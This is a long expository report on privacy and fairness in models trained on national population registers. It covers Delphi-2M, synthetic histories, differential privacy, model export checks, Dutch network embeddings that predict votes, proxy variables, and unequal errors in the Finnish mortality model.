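The argument is convincing for a model of a whole population, but much less so for one fine-tuned on a narrower group, such as everyone who received a particular benefit. It also doesn't show that a register model is harmless. According to Jebreel and colleagues, an outsider can be certain about a hidden attribute only when the data cover everyone. So although full coverage means that membership reveals nothing new about a person, it also makes a memorised diagnosis easier to attribute to the right person.

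### Delphi-2M: trained on volunteers, tested on Danes

Delphi-2M predicts more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past diagnoses, the age at which each first occurred, and facts such as sex, weight and smoking. Its developers, including Moritz Gerstung of the German Cancer Research Center, published it in *Nature* in September 2025. It is a generative transformer that outputs a daily rate for every disease and for death. According to The Decoder's *Delphi 2M predicts disease risks for over 1000 conditions using health records*, the model can also estimate the time until the next event and simulate complete future histories.

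The developers trained Delphi-2M on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank volunteers, then tested it on 1.9 million people in the Danish National Patient Registry without changing its parameters. In the British data, it predicted most diseases at least as accurately as models built for a single disease. Its predictions for the Danes were only slightly less accurate, according to Scientific American's *New AI Tool Predicts Which of 1,000 Diseases Someone May Develop*.

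The test on Danish records left Delphi-2M's parameters unchanged, so the model cannot have memorised those records and an attacker could not extract them from it. A statistical office could evaluate an outside model in the same way, without its residents' records affecting the model's weights. Delphi-2M could still infer a Danish resident's likely illnesses from a partial history.

Despite this test, a country may still need its own training data. Delphi-2M mainly uses diagnoses, which follow international codes. A model based on Danish benefits and municipalities would not transfer as easily. The British data also recorded only the first time a participant had each disease. Degui Zhi, a bioinformatics researcher in Texas, told Scientific American that the number of times someone has had an illness is important for predicting their health.

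### Synthetic histories and the terms of release

Delphi-2M generates one event after another, so it can produce histories of people who do not exist. Its developers trained a second model on these synthetic histories alone, without any real patient's record. If such a model works well, researchers could develop and share methods without access to the original data. This makes synthetic records attractive to register holders, but a record copied from the training data could reveal a real patient's history to anyone who received it.

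A synthetic history can match a real one without having been copied. Thousands of people develop high blood pressure in their fifties and diabetes a few years later, so a synthetic history with those two entries will match real ones by chance. An exact match on a rare combination of ten diagnoses would be more alarming. A sensible check therefore takes equally large sets of training records and records not used in training, and measures the distance from each synthetic history to the nearest record in each set. If the synthetic histories are consistently closer to the training records, the generator has probably copied from them.

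The average distance between synthetic and real histories can still be large even if a few of the thousands of synthetic histories are copied from real people. Training a second model on synthetic histories does not remove this problem, because the second model can reproduce anything the first one copied.

Researchers disagree about how well synthetic data protect patients. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) concludes that such generators preserve privacy, while *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) questions claims of anonymity and examines them through attacks on the generating model. The two positions are partly compatible, since a generator trained on many ordinary records may leak very little, but that would not justify calling every synthetic dataset anonymous.

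Delphi-2M's developers similarly made the code and a synthetic dataset public, so anyone can train a version of the model, but the weights learned from real participants are available only through UK Biobank's access procedures. Diagnostics World News (2025) reports that privacy was the reason for this restriction, although Fitzgerald, one of the developers, found it "difficult to imagine" that anyone could identify people from the derived datasets. This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, though it may well be right.

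The restriction makes sense even if the risk is small. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) warns that people who can download a model's weights can query it repeatedly, modify it and pass it on, and that data are hard to remove once they have influenced the weights. But the exposures at UK Biobank show that this protection is limited, since a file of weights would be as easy to copy as the participants' records.

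### Differential privacy

The tests described so far can find leaks but cannot rule them out. Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit instead. It requires the result of training to be almost the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one person's record, M is a training procedure that includes random noise, and S is any set of models the procedure could produce. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (2026) calls ε the privacy budget and δ the failure probability. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

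The formula limits how much an outsider can learn about membership. Suppose that the outsider initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Jonas was in the training data. If δ is zero, the trained model can raise this belief only to the following levels:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

A claim that a model "uses differential privacy" therefore means little without the value of ε. But the table gives worst-case limits, and real attacks usually achieve much less.

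To train a neural network in this way, the program takes a random batch of people and calculates how each person's record would change the network's parameters. It then clips each change to a maximum size. With a limit of 1, a change of size 0.5 stays the same, but a change of 10 from a very unusual record shrinks to 1. The program adds the clipped changes together, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and updates the parameters. Every step uses some of the privacy budget, so longer training requires more noise or a larger ε. The program must do the same during fine-tuning, or that stage will have no protection.

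Savcisens and colleagues do not list differential privacy among the techniques they used to train life2vec. The random changes to dates and events described earlier may reduce memorisation, but they do not limit any one person's influence on the finished model.

Differential privacy lowers accuracy, mainly for small groups. To publish a number of deaths with differential privacy, a statistical office can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At an ε of 0.1, the published figure will be wrong by about 10 deaths on average. This hardly affects a national total of 20,000, but it makes a count of 12 deaths among people in a rare occupation almost useless. Training a neural network with differential privacy has a similar effect, because clipping reduces the influence of unusual records and noise hides patterns that only a few people share. Those people are also the easiest to identify,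 so the method protects them partly by preventing the model from learning much about them.

It is not yet known how much accuracy a register model would lose under differential privacy. Nemecek and colleagues cite a study of genetic prediction in which differential privacy worked as a defence but made the models measurably less accurate, as well as evidence that large pretrained language models can learn well under it. Jebreel and colleagues consider the loss often unnecessary because realistic membership attacks are so weak. A national register is better suited to differential privacy than a small clinical dataset because it contains enough people to average out a lot of noise.

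The usual definition of differential privacy protects one record, but in a register, a person's events may also appear in relatives' records. If Jonas's unemployment is in four histories, the protection for that fact weakens from ε to about 4ε. Differential privacy also does not prevent inferences about a person from general patterns.

### Checking a model before export

Almost no existing model comes with such a guarantee, so secure research environments need another way to decide whether to release a model. The British project GRAIMATTER wrote recommendations for this decision, and the SACRO-ML software runs some of the checks.

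One set of checks concerns the type of model and its settings. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, predicts by comparing a new person with stored training records, so exporting the model would also export the records. A decision tree can reveal a person if one of its final branches contains only that person. Another set runs membership and attribute inference attacks on the finished model. These attacks require records that the model has not processed, so researchers who hope to export a model need to set some aside before training.

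Because running every attack on every model takes time, *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) proposes checking tree-based models in stages and reserving the slower attacks for models that simpler checks have not cleared. This would suit a model such as the PreFer winner. Neural networks are harder to inspect this way because no single parameter corresponds to a small group of people.

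Denmark's export rules, described earlier, rely on simpler criteria, such as file type. Statistics Denmark's *Regler for hjemtagelse af analyseresultater* also applies them to data researchers bring in from elsewhere. An older version, *Transferring of analysis results*, warns users that the scanner cannot replace manual checks.

These rules are a little ambiguous about trained models. *Export and repatriation* (2026), an unofficial guide for researchers, lists coefficients among the results that may be exported and individual-level data among those that may not. A regression with 20 coefficients clearly belongs in the first category. life2vec's 8.4 million parameters are also coefficients mathematically, but staff could not tell by reading them whether they contained part of someone's history. For now, such models cannot be exported in practice because the usual file formats for neural networks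 are excluded. This is cautious, but it treats a model with strong differential privacy the same as one that has memorised its training data.

Before results can be exported, Statistics Netherlands must confirm that they cannot be traced back to individuals, according to ELAN-DCC's *Exporting data from the external environment*. Confirming this for a neural network would require testing it with attacks like those used on EHRMamba2.

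### When European regulators consider a model anonymous

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, even though it contains parameters instead of records. Regulators should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident.

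Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. This test comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Jebreel and colleagues note that it takes cost, time and available technology into account. A model that anyone can download may need to resist stronger attacks than one that a few employees use inside a closed system. The Board expects developers to document their choice of data, their training methods and their tests against attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction of records.

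The hospital studies show how difficult this judgement could be. Stibbe and colleagues' model had stored some information about individual patients, but too little to be useful to an outsider, so a regulator might reasonably call that risk insignificant. But the result applies only to one model and the attacks that one team tried, so it would not establish that life2vec or Delphi-2M is anonymous.

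The Opinion's standard for anonymity concerns the people whose data trained the model, so a model that passes the Board's test could still be used to infer things about other people. A user who enters such a person's record to estimate their risk of illness or death is processing personal data, even if the model is anonymous.

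## Dutch network embeddings: sensitive traits inferred from ordinary records

Dutch registers do not record how people vote, but in 2025 a research team in the Netherlands predicted, better than chance, which members of a survey panel had voted for a right-wing populist party, using only records of who had lived, worked or studied near whom. The predictions were far too weak to reveal how a particular person voted, and ordinary personal characteristics predicted votes better. Still, the study shows that records that seem harmless can carry information about a sensitive trait, so deleting the sensitive column from a dataset offers little protection.

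### From shared addresses to embeddings

Statistics Netherlands links its registers into a network of the whole population. Pial, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings of Nation-Level Social Networks*, count roughly 17 million people and 1.4 billion ties in the 2018 version, about 82 per person. There are five kinds of tie:

| Context | Whom the network links |
|---|---|
| Family | Parents, children, siblings, grandparents, aunts, uncles and cousins |
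| Household | Everyone living at the same address |
| Neighbourhood | People at the ten nearest addresses and a selection of others within 200 metres |
| Work | Up to 100 people with the same employer, chosen by how near they live |
| School | People in the same year of the same school or course |

A tie means only that two people share a setting. Two colleagues in a large company may never have met.

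The voting team merged the five kinds of tie into one network and turned each person's position in it into an embedding. Its main method, DeepWalk, starts at one person, moves to a randomly chosen contact, then to a random contact of that contact, for up to 20 steps. If the invented Jonas lived in the Netherlands, a walk from him might lead to his sister, then her colleague, then the colleague's neighbour. DeepWalk makes 10 or 100 such walks from every person, then trains a small neural network to predict which people appear close together in them. People who often appear close together get similar embeddings. The method doesn't use age, income or country of birth. The team produced 160 versions of the embeddings by varying the settings and also trying a second method.

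### Predicting populist votes

The voting data came from the LISS panel, the survey also used in PreFer. Members reported which party they voted for in the November 2023 parliamentary election, and the team classed four parties (PVV, BBB, JA21 and FvD) as right-wing populist. The team linked 6,063 members to the network. The rest had opted out or could not be matched.

Of these members, 1,084 reported a populist vote, about 24 percent of those who named a party, while the four parties won 31 percent of the national vote. Populist voters may be less willing to join a panel or reveal their choice, and some people may have changed their minds late. The models therefore learned to predict reported votes, which can differ from actual votes.

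The team compared the embeddings with a set of personal characteristics that included age, sex, income, education and parents' birthplace, as well as survey answers about personality, happiness and trust in the government. On average, models that used only embeddings had an AUC 0.09 lower than models that used the personal characteristics. Adding the embeddings to the characteristics lowered the AUC by 0.012 on average. Only the best few of the 160 versions gave a slight improvement, and picking the best of so many tends to overstate performance. The study does not show how the embeddings would compare with age, sex and education alone.

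The team looked most closely at a model that combined embeddings with personal characteristics. Its AUC was 0.743, averaged over several outcomes, including not voting and not answering the question. The team concluded that the model's predictions were not good enough to fill in the votes of the whole population, and did not intend the models for use in elections.

The study's design is more worrying than its accuracy. About 6,000 people agreed to have their answers linked, but because the embeddings cover everyone, a model trained on those answers could estimate the politics of millions of people who were never asked. The only safeguards are the weakness of the predictions and Statistics Netherlands' rules.

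### What the embeddings had picked up about education

To find out what the embeddings contained, the team transformed them so that each number reflected a more distinct part of the network's structure. One number was strongly associated with populist voting, and the team then calculated how much each type of tie contributed to that number.

Ties between university classmates were associated with less populist voting, and ties between vocational classmates with more. Primary and secondary school ties made little difference on average. The pattern also varied with people's own level of education, but not with their sex or number of foreign-born parents. The embeddings in effect contained some information about education, although they were built without data on anyone's qualifications.

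The embeddings and the education column both helped to predict votes when the same model used them together, so the embeddings held some information that the column did not. An embedding might also be useful where the education register has no entry, as was the case for 31 percent of the linked panel members, because their former classmates could give a rough idea of what is missing.

The association was stronger across municipalities, where the relevant part of the network correlated at about 0.6 with the populist share of the vote, and education levels correlated at about 0.8. Averages over thousands of residents hide the differences between neighbours, so these correlations are weak evidence of how well anyone could guess one resident's vote. The study also can't show that going to university changes how people vote, because those who go may already have differed from those who don't.

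Pial and colleagues tested embeddings of the same network on 13 other tasks, with very uneven results. Their model predicted which survey members identified as Turkish with an AUC above 0.8, but the test group had only about 1,090 people, and probably few of them identified as Turkish. The model did no better than guessing at predicting who was currently taking medication for anxiety or depression. Embeddings from 2016 explained about 26 percent of the variation in the logarithm of gross income in 2022. The embeddings also preserve close family ties, since a model given the embeddings of two people could distinguish twins from unrelated pairs almost perfectly.

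These differences make sense if the network mainly reflects traits that sort people into homes, schools and jobs. *Socio-economic Segregation in a Population-Scale Social Network* (2023) studies this sorting by adding households' income, education and migration background to the Dutch network. People with depression do not usually live or work together because of their condition, so their ties reveal little about it. Hospital and benefit histories might reveal more, since they contain different information.

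The voting result may understate what the network can reveal, because the voting team discarded information about whether each tie came from family, work or another context. Pial and colleagues kept that information, and it improved the predictions in all 13 tasks.

### How weak clues add up

A proxy variable is a recorded item that stands in for another. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, a course text, gives the example of occupation, which can be a proxy for gender because many jobs are held mostly by one gender. Several proxies combined can predict a person's trait well, although one alone often cannot.

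Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 10,000 belong to a minority, and that each of three clues applies to 40 percent of the minority and 10 percent of everyone else. The clues might be a type of job, a neighbourhood and a school. If they are independent within each group, the numbers are:

| Clues that apply | Minority | Everyone else | Chance of belonging to the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
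| None checked | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| First | 400 | 900 | 31% |
| First and second | 160 | 90 | 64% |
| All three | 64 | 9 | 88% |

Each clue multiplies the odds of belonging to the minority by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, then 16:9, then 64:9. None of the clues is itself sensitive, and each applies to more people outside the minority than inside it. But the 88 percent holds only for the 73 people with all three clues, and 936 members of the minority lack at least one. An inference can therefore be very reliable for a few people and still miss most of the group.

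Real clues usually overlap. If everyone in the neighbourhood went to the same school and nobody else did, the school would add no information and the probability would stay at 31 percent. With a partial overlap, 60 percent of the minority members with the first clue might also have the second, compared with 30 percent of the others. That leaves 240 minority members and 270 others, a probability of 47 percent. Multiplying the odds as if the clues were independent would give 64 percent, which is too high.

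Ordinary records can also reveal more in combination than separately. Among Dutch students in 2014, younger students were generally less likely to have a non-European migration background, but those aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their parents were much more likely to have one. A neural network can learn such combinations, so checking columns one at a time will not find every proxy.

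*Classification*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, explains that if a developer removes a sensitive attribute that a model used, training will tend to find a "redundant encoding" of it in the remaining data, and the new model may make essentially the same predictions. For example, removing the origin token from life2vec would leave 2,000 other tokens from which a model might partly reconstruct it.

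### The Dutch student grant checks

The figures on students come from a case in which proxies contributed to real harm. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO gave students a risk score to help decide whom to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The score used only the type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, sorted the students of 2014 into three clusters by these characteristics:

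| Cluster | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |

The agency scored more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced 61 million euros in compensation. The agency calculated the scores using simple rules, without machine learning, so even a simple model can disadvantage a group through proxies.

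These figures do not show how often each group broke the rules, because the agency knew this only for the 3,179 students in the data whom it had reviewed by hand. The risk score also did not explain all the unequal treatment. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), inspectors visited students of non-European descent more often even when their score was low.

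### When the recorded outcome is itself a proxy

Like the inputs described so far, the outcome a model learns to predict can be a proxy. In a register, a hospital contact stands in for illness, so a person who is ill but avoids hospitals counts as healthy. Death is a much better target in this respect because registers record it directly.

The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that the programmes offered specially trained nurses and additional appointments, and that the designers used past spending as a measure of medical need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because unequal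 access to care meant that less money was spent on them. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, which uses the same case to test a method for finding biased outcomes, notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. Comparing error rates between groups, as researchers have done for a Finnish mortality model, is therefore useful only if the recorded outcome means the same thing in each group.

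Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found that when the recorded outcome is a flawed measure of the real one, adding data can worsen predictions of the real outcome, even though it normally improves predictions of the recorded one. For example, two people may have made the same number of hospital visits, though one lives next to the hospital and the other an hour away. The person nearby probably goes for smaller complaints, so is likely to be healthier but to make more visits in future. A model that learns to predict visits from the address will give the healthier person the higher score.

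They proved a general condition for this. Let Y be the real outcome, Y′ the recorded one, Z the extra item and X everything else the model uses. If the model's prediction changes linearly with Z, then leaving out Z improves predictions of Y whenever

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs on average.

In the example, people who live near the hospital tend to have less illness but more visits. A developer can measure only the link with visits, because illness itself is missing from the data. When the researchers applied the idea to 25,918 American arrest cases, they had to simulate who had really reoffended. The decision to drop an item therefore depends on an assumption about how the records were produced.

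Regulation has also changed since 2019. A 2024 US rule prohibits discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. According to the American College of Radiology, health providers had to comply by May 2025 and make reasonable efforts to identify where they use such tools, but political changes made enforcement uncertain. A federal court later struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. The US health department said the core protections remain in effect (HHS, 2026).

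### Should developers remove proxies?

The case for removing an input is strongest where a prediction can lead to a penalty. It is hard to justify investigating a student who lives near her parents just because other people at the same distance broke the rules. After the grant scandal, Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) called for strict regulation of such risk profiling. Removing an input can also have little effect on accuracy. The Dutch embeddings barely improved predictions of votes once the model had personal characteristics, and the PreFer team that built hundreds of variables from people's contacts did no better than its rivals. If network data barely improve a model, there is little reason to accept the risk that they reveal ethnicity. Where the recorded outcome is flawed, removing an input may even make the model better at predicting the outcome that matters.

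Opponents reply that many proxies also carry real information about risk. Occupation may reveal a person's likely country of birth, but it is also linked to heavy lifting, night shifts and exposure to chemicals. life2vec could still predict death fairly well from labour records alone, and a doctor offering check-ups to people at high risk would miss some of them if the model ignored their work. *Classification* points out that the right medication sometimes differs by race for legitimate reasons, so forcing treatment to be unrelated to race could harm patients. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) cites the related objection that leaving out protected attributes may make predictions worse for every group.

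Removing every proxy is rarely possible, and trying to cancel their effect can produce odd results. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examined models that are trained to give similar results across groups but do not receive the sensitive attribute when making predictions. Such models can still treat groups differently through related features. A hiring model trained this way to select more women might favour anyone with a typically female work history, which would help some men but not a woman who had worked as a welder.

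The disagreement is partly about different uses. A proxy that helps find sick people for a check-up may be worth keeping, even if it would be hard to justify in a fraud investigation. Distinguishing between uses doesn't settle cases such as insurance, where the same prediction helps one customer and hurts another.

Testing whether a model treats groups differently requires data on the sensitive attribute, whichever inputs the model uses. DUO held no data on students' migration background, and earlier investigations had to rely on surnames. Holstege and colleagues also tested software that searches for unequally treated clusters without such data. It correctly identified the vocational students who lived near their parents, but finding out how many of them had a non-European background required figures from Statistics Netherlands.

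European data protection law restricts the collection of ethnicity and other sensitive data, so an agency may be unable to hold such data. In the grant case, Statistics Netherlands matched the students to its registers and returned only group totals, which let the auditors check for bias without learning any student's background. To protect privacy, the office rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people, so the auditors could not use the totals to check how the score affected the smallest minorities.

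## The Finnish mortality model: unequal errors across groups

Vabalas, Hartonen and colleagues (2024) trained a deep learning model to predict which people in Finland would die within a year. They published the results in *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland*, whose full title calls the prediction "an accurate but unfair aging marker". A model can be both accurate and unfair because accuracy is an average over everyone, while the errors may fall more heavily on some groups. Whether they do depends partly on how one counts errors. Equal treatment has several reasonable definitions, and two mathematical results from 2016 and 2017 show that a mortality model cannot satisfy all of them.

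### The data and the task

The Finnish researchers used records of 5.4 million people, roughly the population of Finland. The data included more than 8,000 features (recorded items that a model can use) and went back up to 50 years, compared with eight years for life2vec. The researchers compared their model with a simpler baseline, examined the results by cause of death, and tested the model on deaths from COVID-19. An ageing marker is meant to measure general frailty, so it should work for a new disease as well as for familiar ones.

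One of the researchers, Andrea Ganna, also led the European project that set up the research database FinRegistry. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, it combines 19 Finnish registers on health care, medicines, vaccinations, family ties and social and economic circumstances. It covers everyone who lived in Finland on 1 January 2010 and their parents, spouses, children and siblings, about 7.2 million people in all.

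Age differences contribute a lot to a high AUC for a whole population. A model can rank an 88-year-old who died above a 45-year-old who survived with little use of their medical records, but it can't use age to rank one 88-year-old above another. *Nordic Multimorbidity Index, Charlson, Elixhauser and count-based comorbidity indices for mortality risk*, a study of all Swedes aged 40 and over, found that an index of diagnoses and prescriptions only marginally improved on age and sex in ranking people by risk of death. The AUC was also lower in each older age group.

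Errors also differ between groups in hospital predictions. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model that predicts death within 30 days among intensive care patients. Its overall AUC of 0.90 hid a gap between age groups, with 0.95 for patients aged 18 to 49 and 0.85 for those aged 80 and over. The model was therefore least reliable in the oldest group, which had the highest death rate, at 17 percent.

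### Four measures of equal treatment

Suppose that a model predicts death within a year in two groups of 10,000 people. In group A, 2 percent die, and in group B, 1 percent. The model has the same recall and the same false-alarm rate (the share of survivors it flags) in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who die | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged people who die | 160 | 80 |
| Flagged people who survive | 980 | 990 |
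| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 14% | 7.5% |

This model is fair by two common measures. It flags the same share of each group among people who will die (equal recall) and among people who will survive (equal false-alarm rates). But it fails a third measure, equal precision, because flagged people in group A are almost twice as likely to die as flagged people in group B. A doctor who treated all flagged patients alike would overreact to the flags in group B or underreact to those in group A.

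The fourth measure is calibration within groups, which requires the predicted probabilities to match what happens in each group separately.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the first three measures depend on one another. In a group with base rate p, false alarms make up a share FPR × (1 − p) of all people, and correctly flagged deaths make up a share recall × p. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of false alarms per correct flag, which is also (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Rearranged, this becomes

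FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall.

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision, they cannot also have the same recall and the same false-alarm rate. To raise precision in group B to 14 percent while keeping recall at 80 percent, the model would have to cut its false-alarm rate there to 4.9 percent. Survivors in group A would then be about twice as likely as those in group B to get a false alarm. Raising recall instead, with the false-alarm rate left at 10 percent, would not work because the model would have to correctly flag 162 deaths in a group where only 100 people die.

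Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, an American score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The company that sold the score replied that a high rating was equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct, and because 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in the Broward County, Florida, data reoffended, equal precision made some difference in error rates unavoidable.

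*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. Its conditions are calibration within groups and equal average scores across groups, separately for people who have the outcome and people who do not.

The conflict follows in a few steps. Let x be the average score of people who die and y the average score of survivors, and suppose that both are the same in every group. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

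p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which gives y ÷ (1 − x) = p ÷ (1 − p).

The left side is the same for all groups, but the right side changes with the base rate, so two groups with different base rates can satisfy the equation only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the model predicts every death perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

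Death rates differ by age, sex and income, so every realistic mortality model will be unequal across groups on at least one of these fairness measures. Calling a model unfair is therefore informative only if one says which measure it fails. But the theorems don't make every gap unavoidable. If a model has both lower recall and more false alarms in one group, it works less well for that group, and better information might fix this without making anyone else worse off.

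### Scores that bring help and scores that bring scrutiny

The choice of measure depends on what happens to people after the model flags them. In CORDIS's *AI-driven approaches to personalised healthcare*, Ganna suggests using models to select people for cancer screening or a heart check-up, and asks whether citizens would accept a model that decides who gets a vaccine first. In such cases the worst error is usually missing someone who needed help, so equal recall across groups matters most.

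*Development of a Mortality Prediction Model for Incarcerated Adults* describes a model of this kind, which identifies prisoners who may need palliative care. Among prisoners who died, it flagged 51 percent of white prisoners, 49 percent of Black prisoners and 40 percent of Hispanic prisoners, using a cut-off of a 5 percent risk of death within two years. The rest would miss the offer of care. The difference between Hispanic and white prisoners could be due to chance because the confidence intervals overlap, and most fairness measures fell within the ranges that researchers commonly accept.

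If a flag brings scrutiny, such as a fraud investigation or a visit from child protection officers, the false-alarm rate matters more. Chouldechova calculated the effect of a simple sentencing rule that gives everyone rated high risk a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in punishment between two groups is the extra sentence multiplied by the difference in false-alarm rates. If the extra sentence is ten months and the rates are 10 and 5 percent, such people in the first group serve half a month more on average than those in the second. The extra time falls only on those wrongly rated high risk, who each serve ten more months.

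Looking at only one measure can hide a serious failure. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* reports that its best model was about equally good across ethnic groups at recognising children without a mental health problem, so it would pass a test of equal false-alarm rates. But it identified none of the Black children in the test data who had such a problem. There may have been few of them, but a model that finds none can't be used to offer them support.

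Some uses don't fit neatly into either category. A health service with 1,000 appointments must also consider precision, because each false alarm takes an appointment from someone who may need it. An offer of help can also do harm, for example when a cancer scan leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

### Why errors differ between groups

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) lists the main causes of unequal performance: models of the wrong form, sparse data, populations that differ from the training data, and biased sampling. A national register largely avoids biased sampling because it includes every resident, but it holds more information about some residents than others.

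If two 60-year-old women both had a heart operation at 45, but one has always lived in Finland and the other moved there at 50, the Finnish registers contain only the first woman's operation. A model will tend to underestimate the second woman's risk because it gives her the risk of women with no recorded operation, most of whom have healthy hearts. Missing records like hers may partly explain why life2vec performed differently for people born in Denmark and people born elsewhere.

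Researchers sometimes remove people with short records before testing a model. *Predicting Melanoma Impact on the Swedish Healthcare System from the Adult Population* excluded everyone who migrated during the period that supplied the model's input data, because their records were incomplete. Excluding them is a reasonable way to get clean data, but the test then can't show how well the model works for recent arrivals, for whom it might work worst. Swedish registers also contain no data on ethnicity, so the study compared people who were born in Sweden and had two Swedish-born parents with everyone else.

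Illnesses can also be missing from the records of people who have lived in a country all their lives. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared the medical records of 134,513 American volunteers with what the volunteers reported. People who had delayed care or struggled to afford it had an average of 2.0 unrecorded conditions, compared with 1.7 for everyone else. Among those who reported high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing from the records of 47 percent of people with poor access to care and 41 percent of the others.

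The researchers then trained a model to predict who would get a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within two years:

| Access to care | Recall |
|---|---|
| No reported problems | 66.4% |
| Problems affording care | 58.2% |
| Delayed care | 57.0% |

The AUC did not differ significantly between the groups, and people with poor access had slightly fewer false alarms. Both results are what one would expect if missing diagnoses lowered people's scores. The model could still rank people within each group fairly well, but more of those at high risk fell below the common cut-off.

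The size of the gap is much less certain than Zink and colleagues report. About 310 of the 52,046 people in this part of the study (0.6 percent) developed diabetes, and perhaps 110 of those had delayed care. With so few cases, the margin of error for recall in the delayed-care group should be around 9 percentage points in each direction, but the paper gives 0.7. Counting everyone in the group, including people who never developed diabetes, would produce a margin of about 0.7. Undiagnosed diabetes could make the true recall even lower for people who rarely see a doctor.

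Other research supports the same explanation. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review of American studies, describes an asthma prediction model whose balanced error rate was 35 percent higher for the poorest quarter of children than for better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41 percent of the poorer children and 24 percent of the others. Cost is probably a smaller barrier to care in the Nordic countries, where taxes pay for most health care, but people there also need to see a doctor before a diagnosis can enter a register.

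The third problem is that some groups are small. Suppose that night work triples the risk of death in a group that makes up 1 percent of the population and has no effect on anyone else. A model that gives night work a single weight for everyone will set it close to zero, because that is right for 99 people out of 100. A neural network can learn a separate pattern for the group, but only if the data include enough deaths in that group. A group that makes up 0.1 percent of 5.4 million people has 5,400 members. If 1 percent of them die in a year, researchers have 54 deaths to split between training and testing the model. Even if they used all 54 for testing, a recall of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

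### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent test to a register study comes from the Netherlands. Parsons, Girwar and colleagues (2026), in *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, linked the family doctors' records of 112,872 patients to data from Statistics Netherlands on income, wealth and migration background. They trained several models to predict who would go into hospital the following year, then compared patients with a Dutch background and patients with a non-Western migration background:

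| Model | Missed hospitalisations, Dutch | Missed hospitalisations, non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on diagnoses | 33.3% | 34.9% |
| Same, trained on equal numbers from each group | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Logistic regression on prescriptions | 38.4% | 40.2% |
| Gradient-boosted trees on diagnoses | 80.8% | 83.7% |

All four models missed slightly more of the non-Western patients. Each gap is small enough to be chance, since only about 420 non-Western patients in the test data went into hospital, which gives a margin of error of 4 to 5 points for the first model. The fact that all four gaps go in the same direction adds only a little evidence, because the researchers tested the models on the same patients.

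Whether the first model was unfair to non-Western patients depends on the measure. It missed more of them, but its precision (18.7 compared with 18.2 percent) and overall accuracy were slightly higher for them. Judging by the published figures, it also falsely flagged about 28 percent of the non-Western patients who stayed out of hospital, compared with 33 percent of the Dutch ones. Parsons and colleagues describe a modest bias in favour of non-Western patients in their abstract, but warn in their discussion that the model may underestimate these patients' risk. The warning is more relevant to a programme that offers preventive care.

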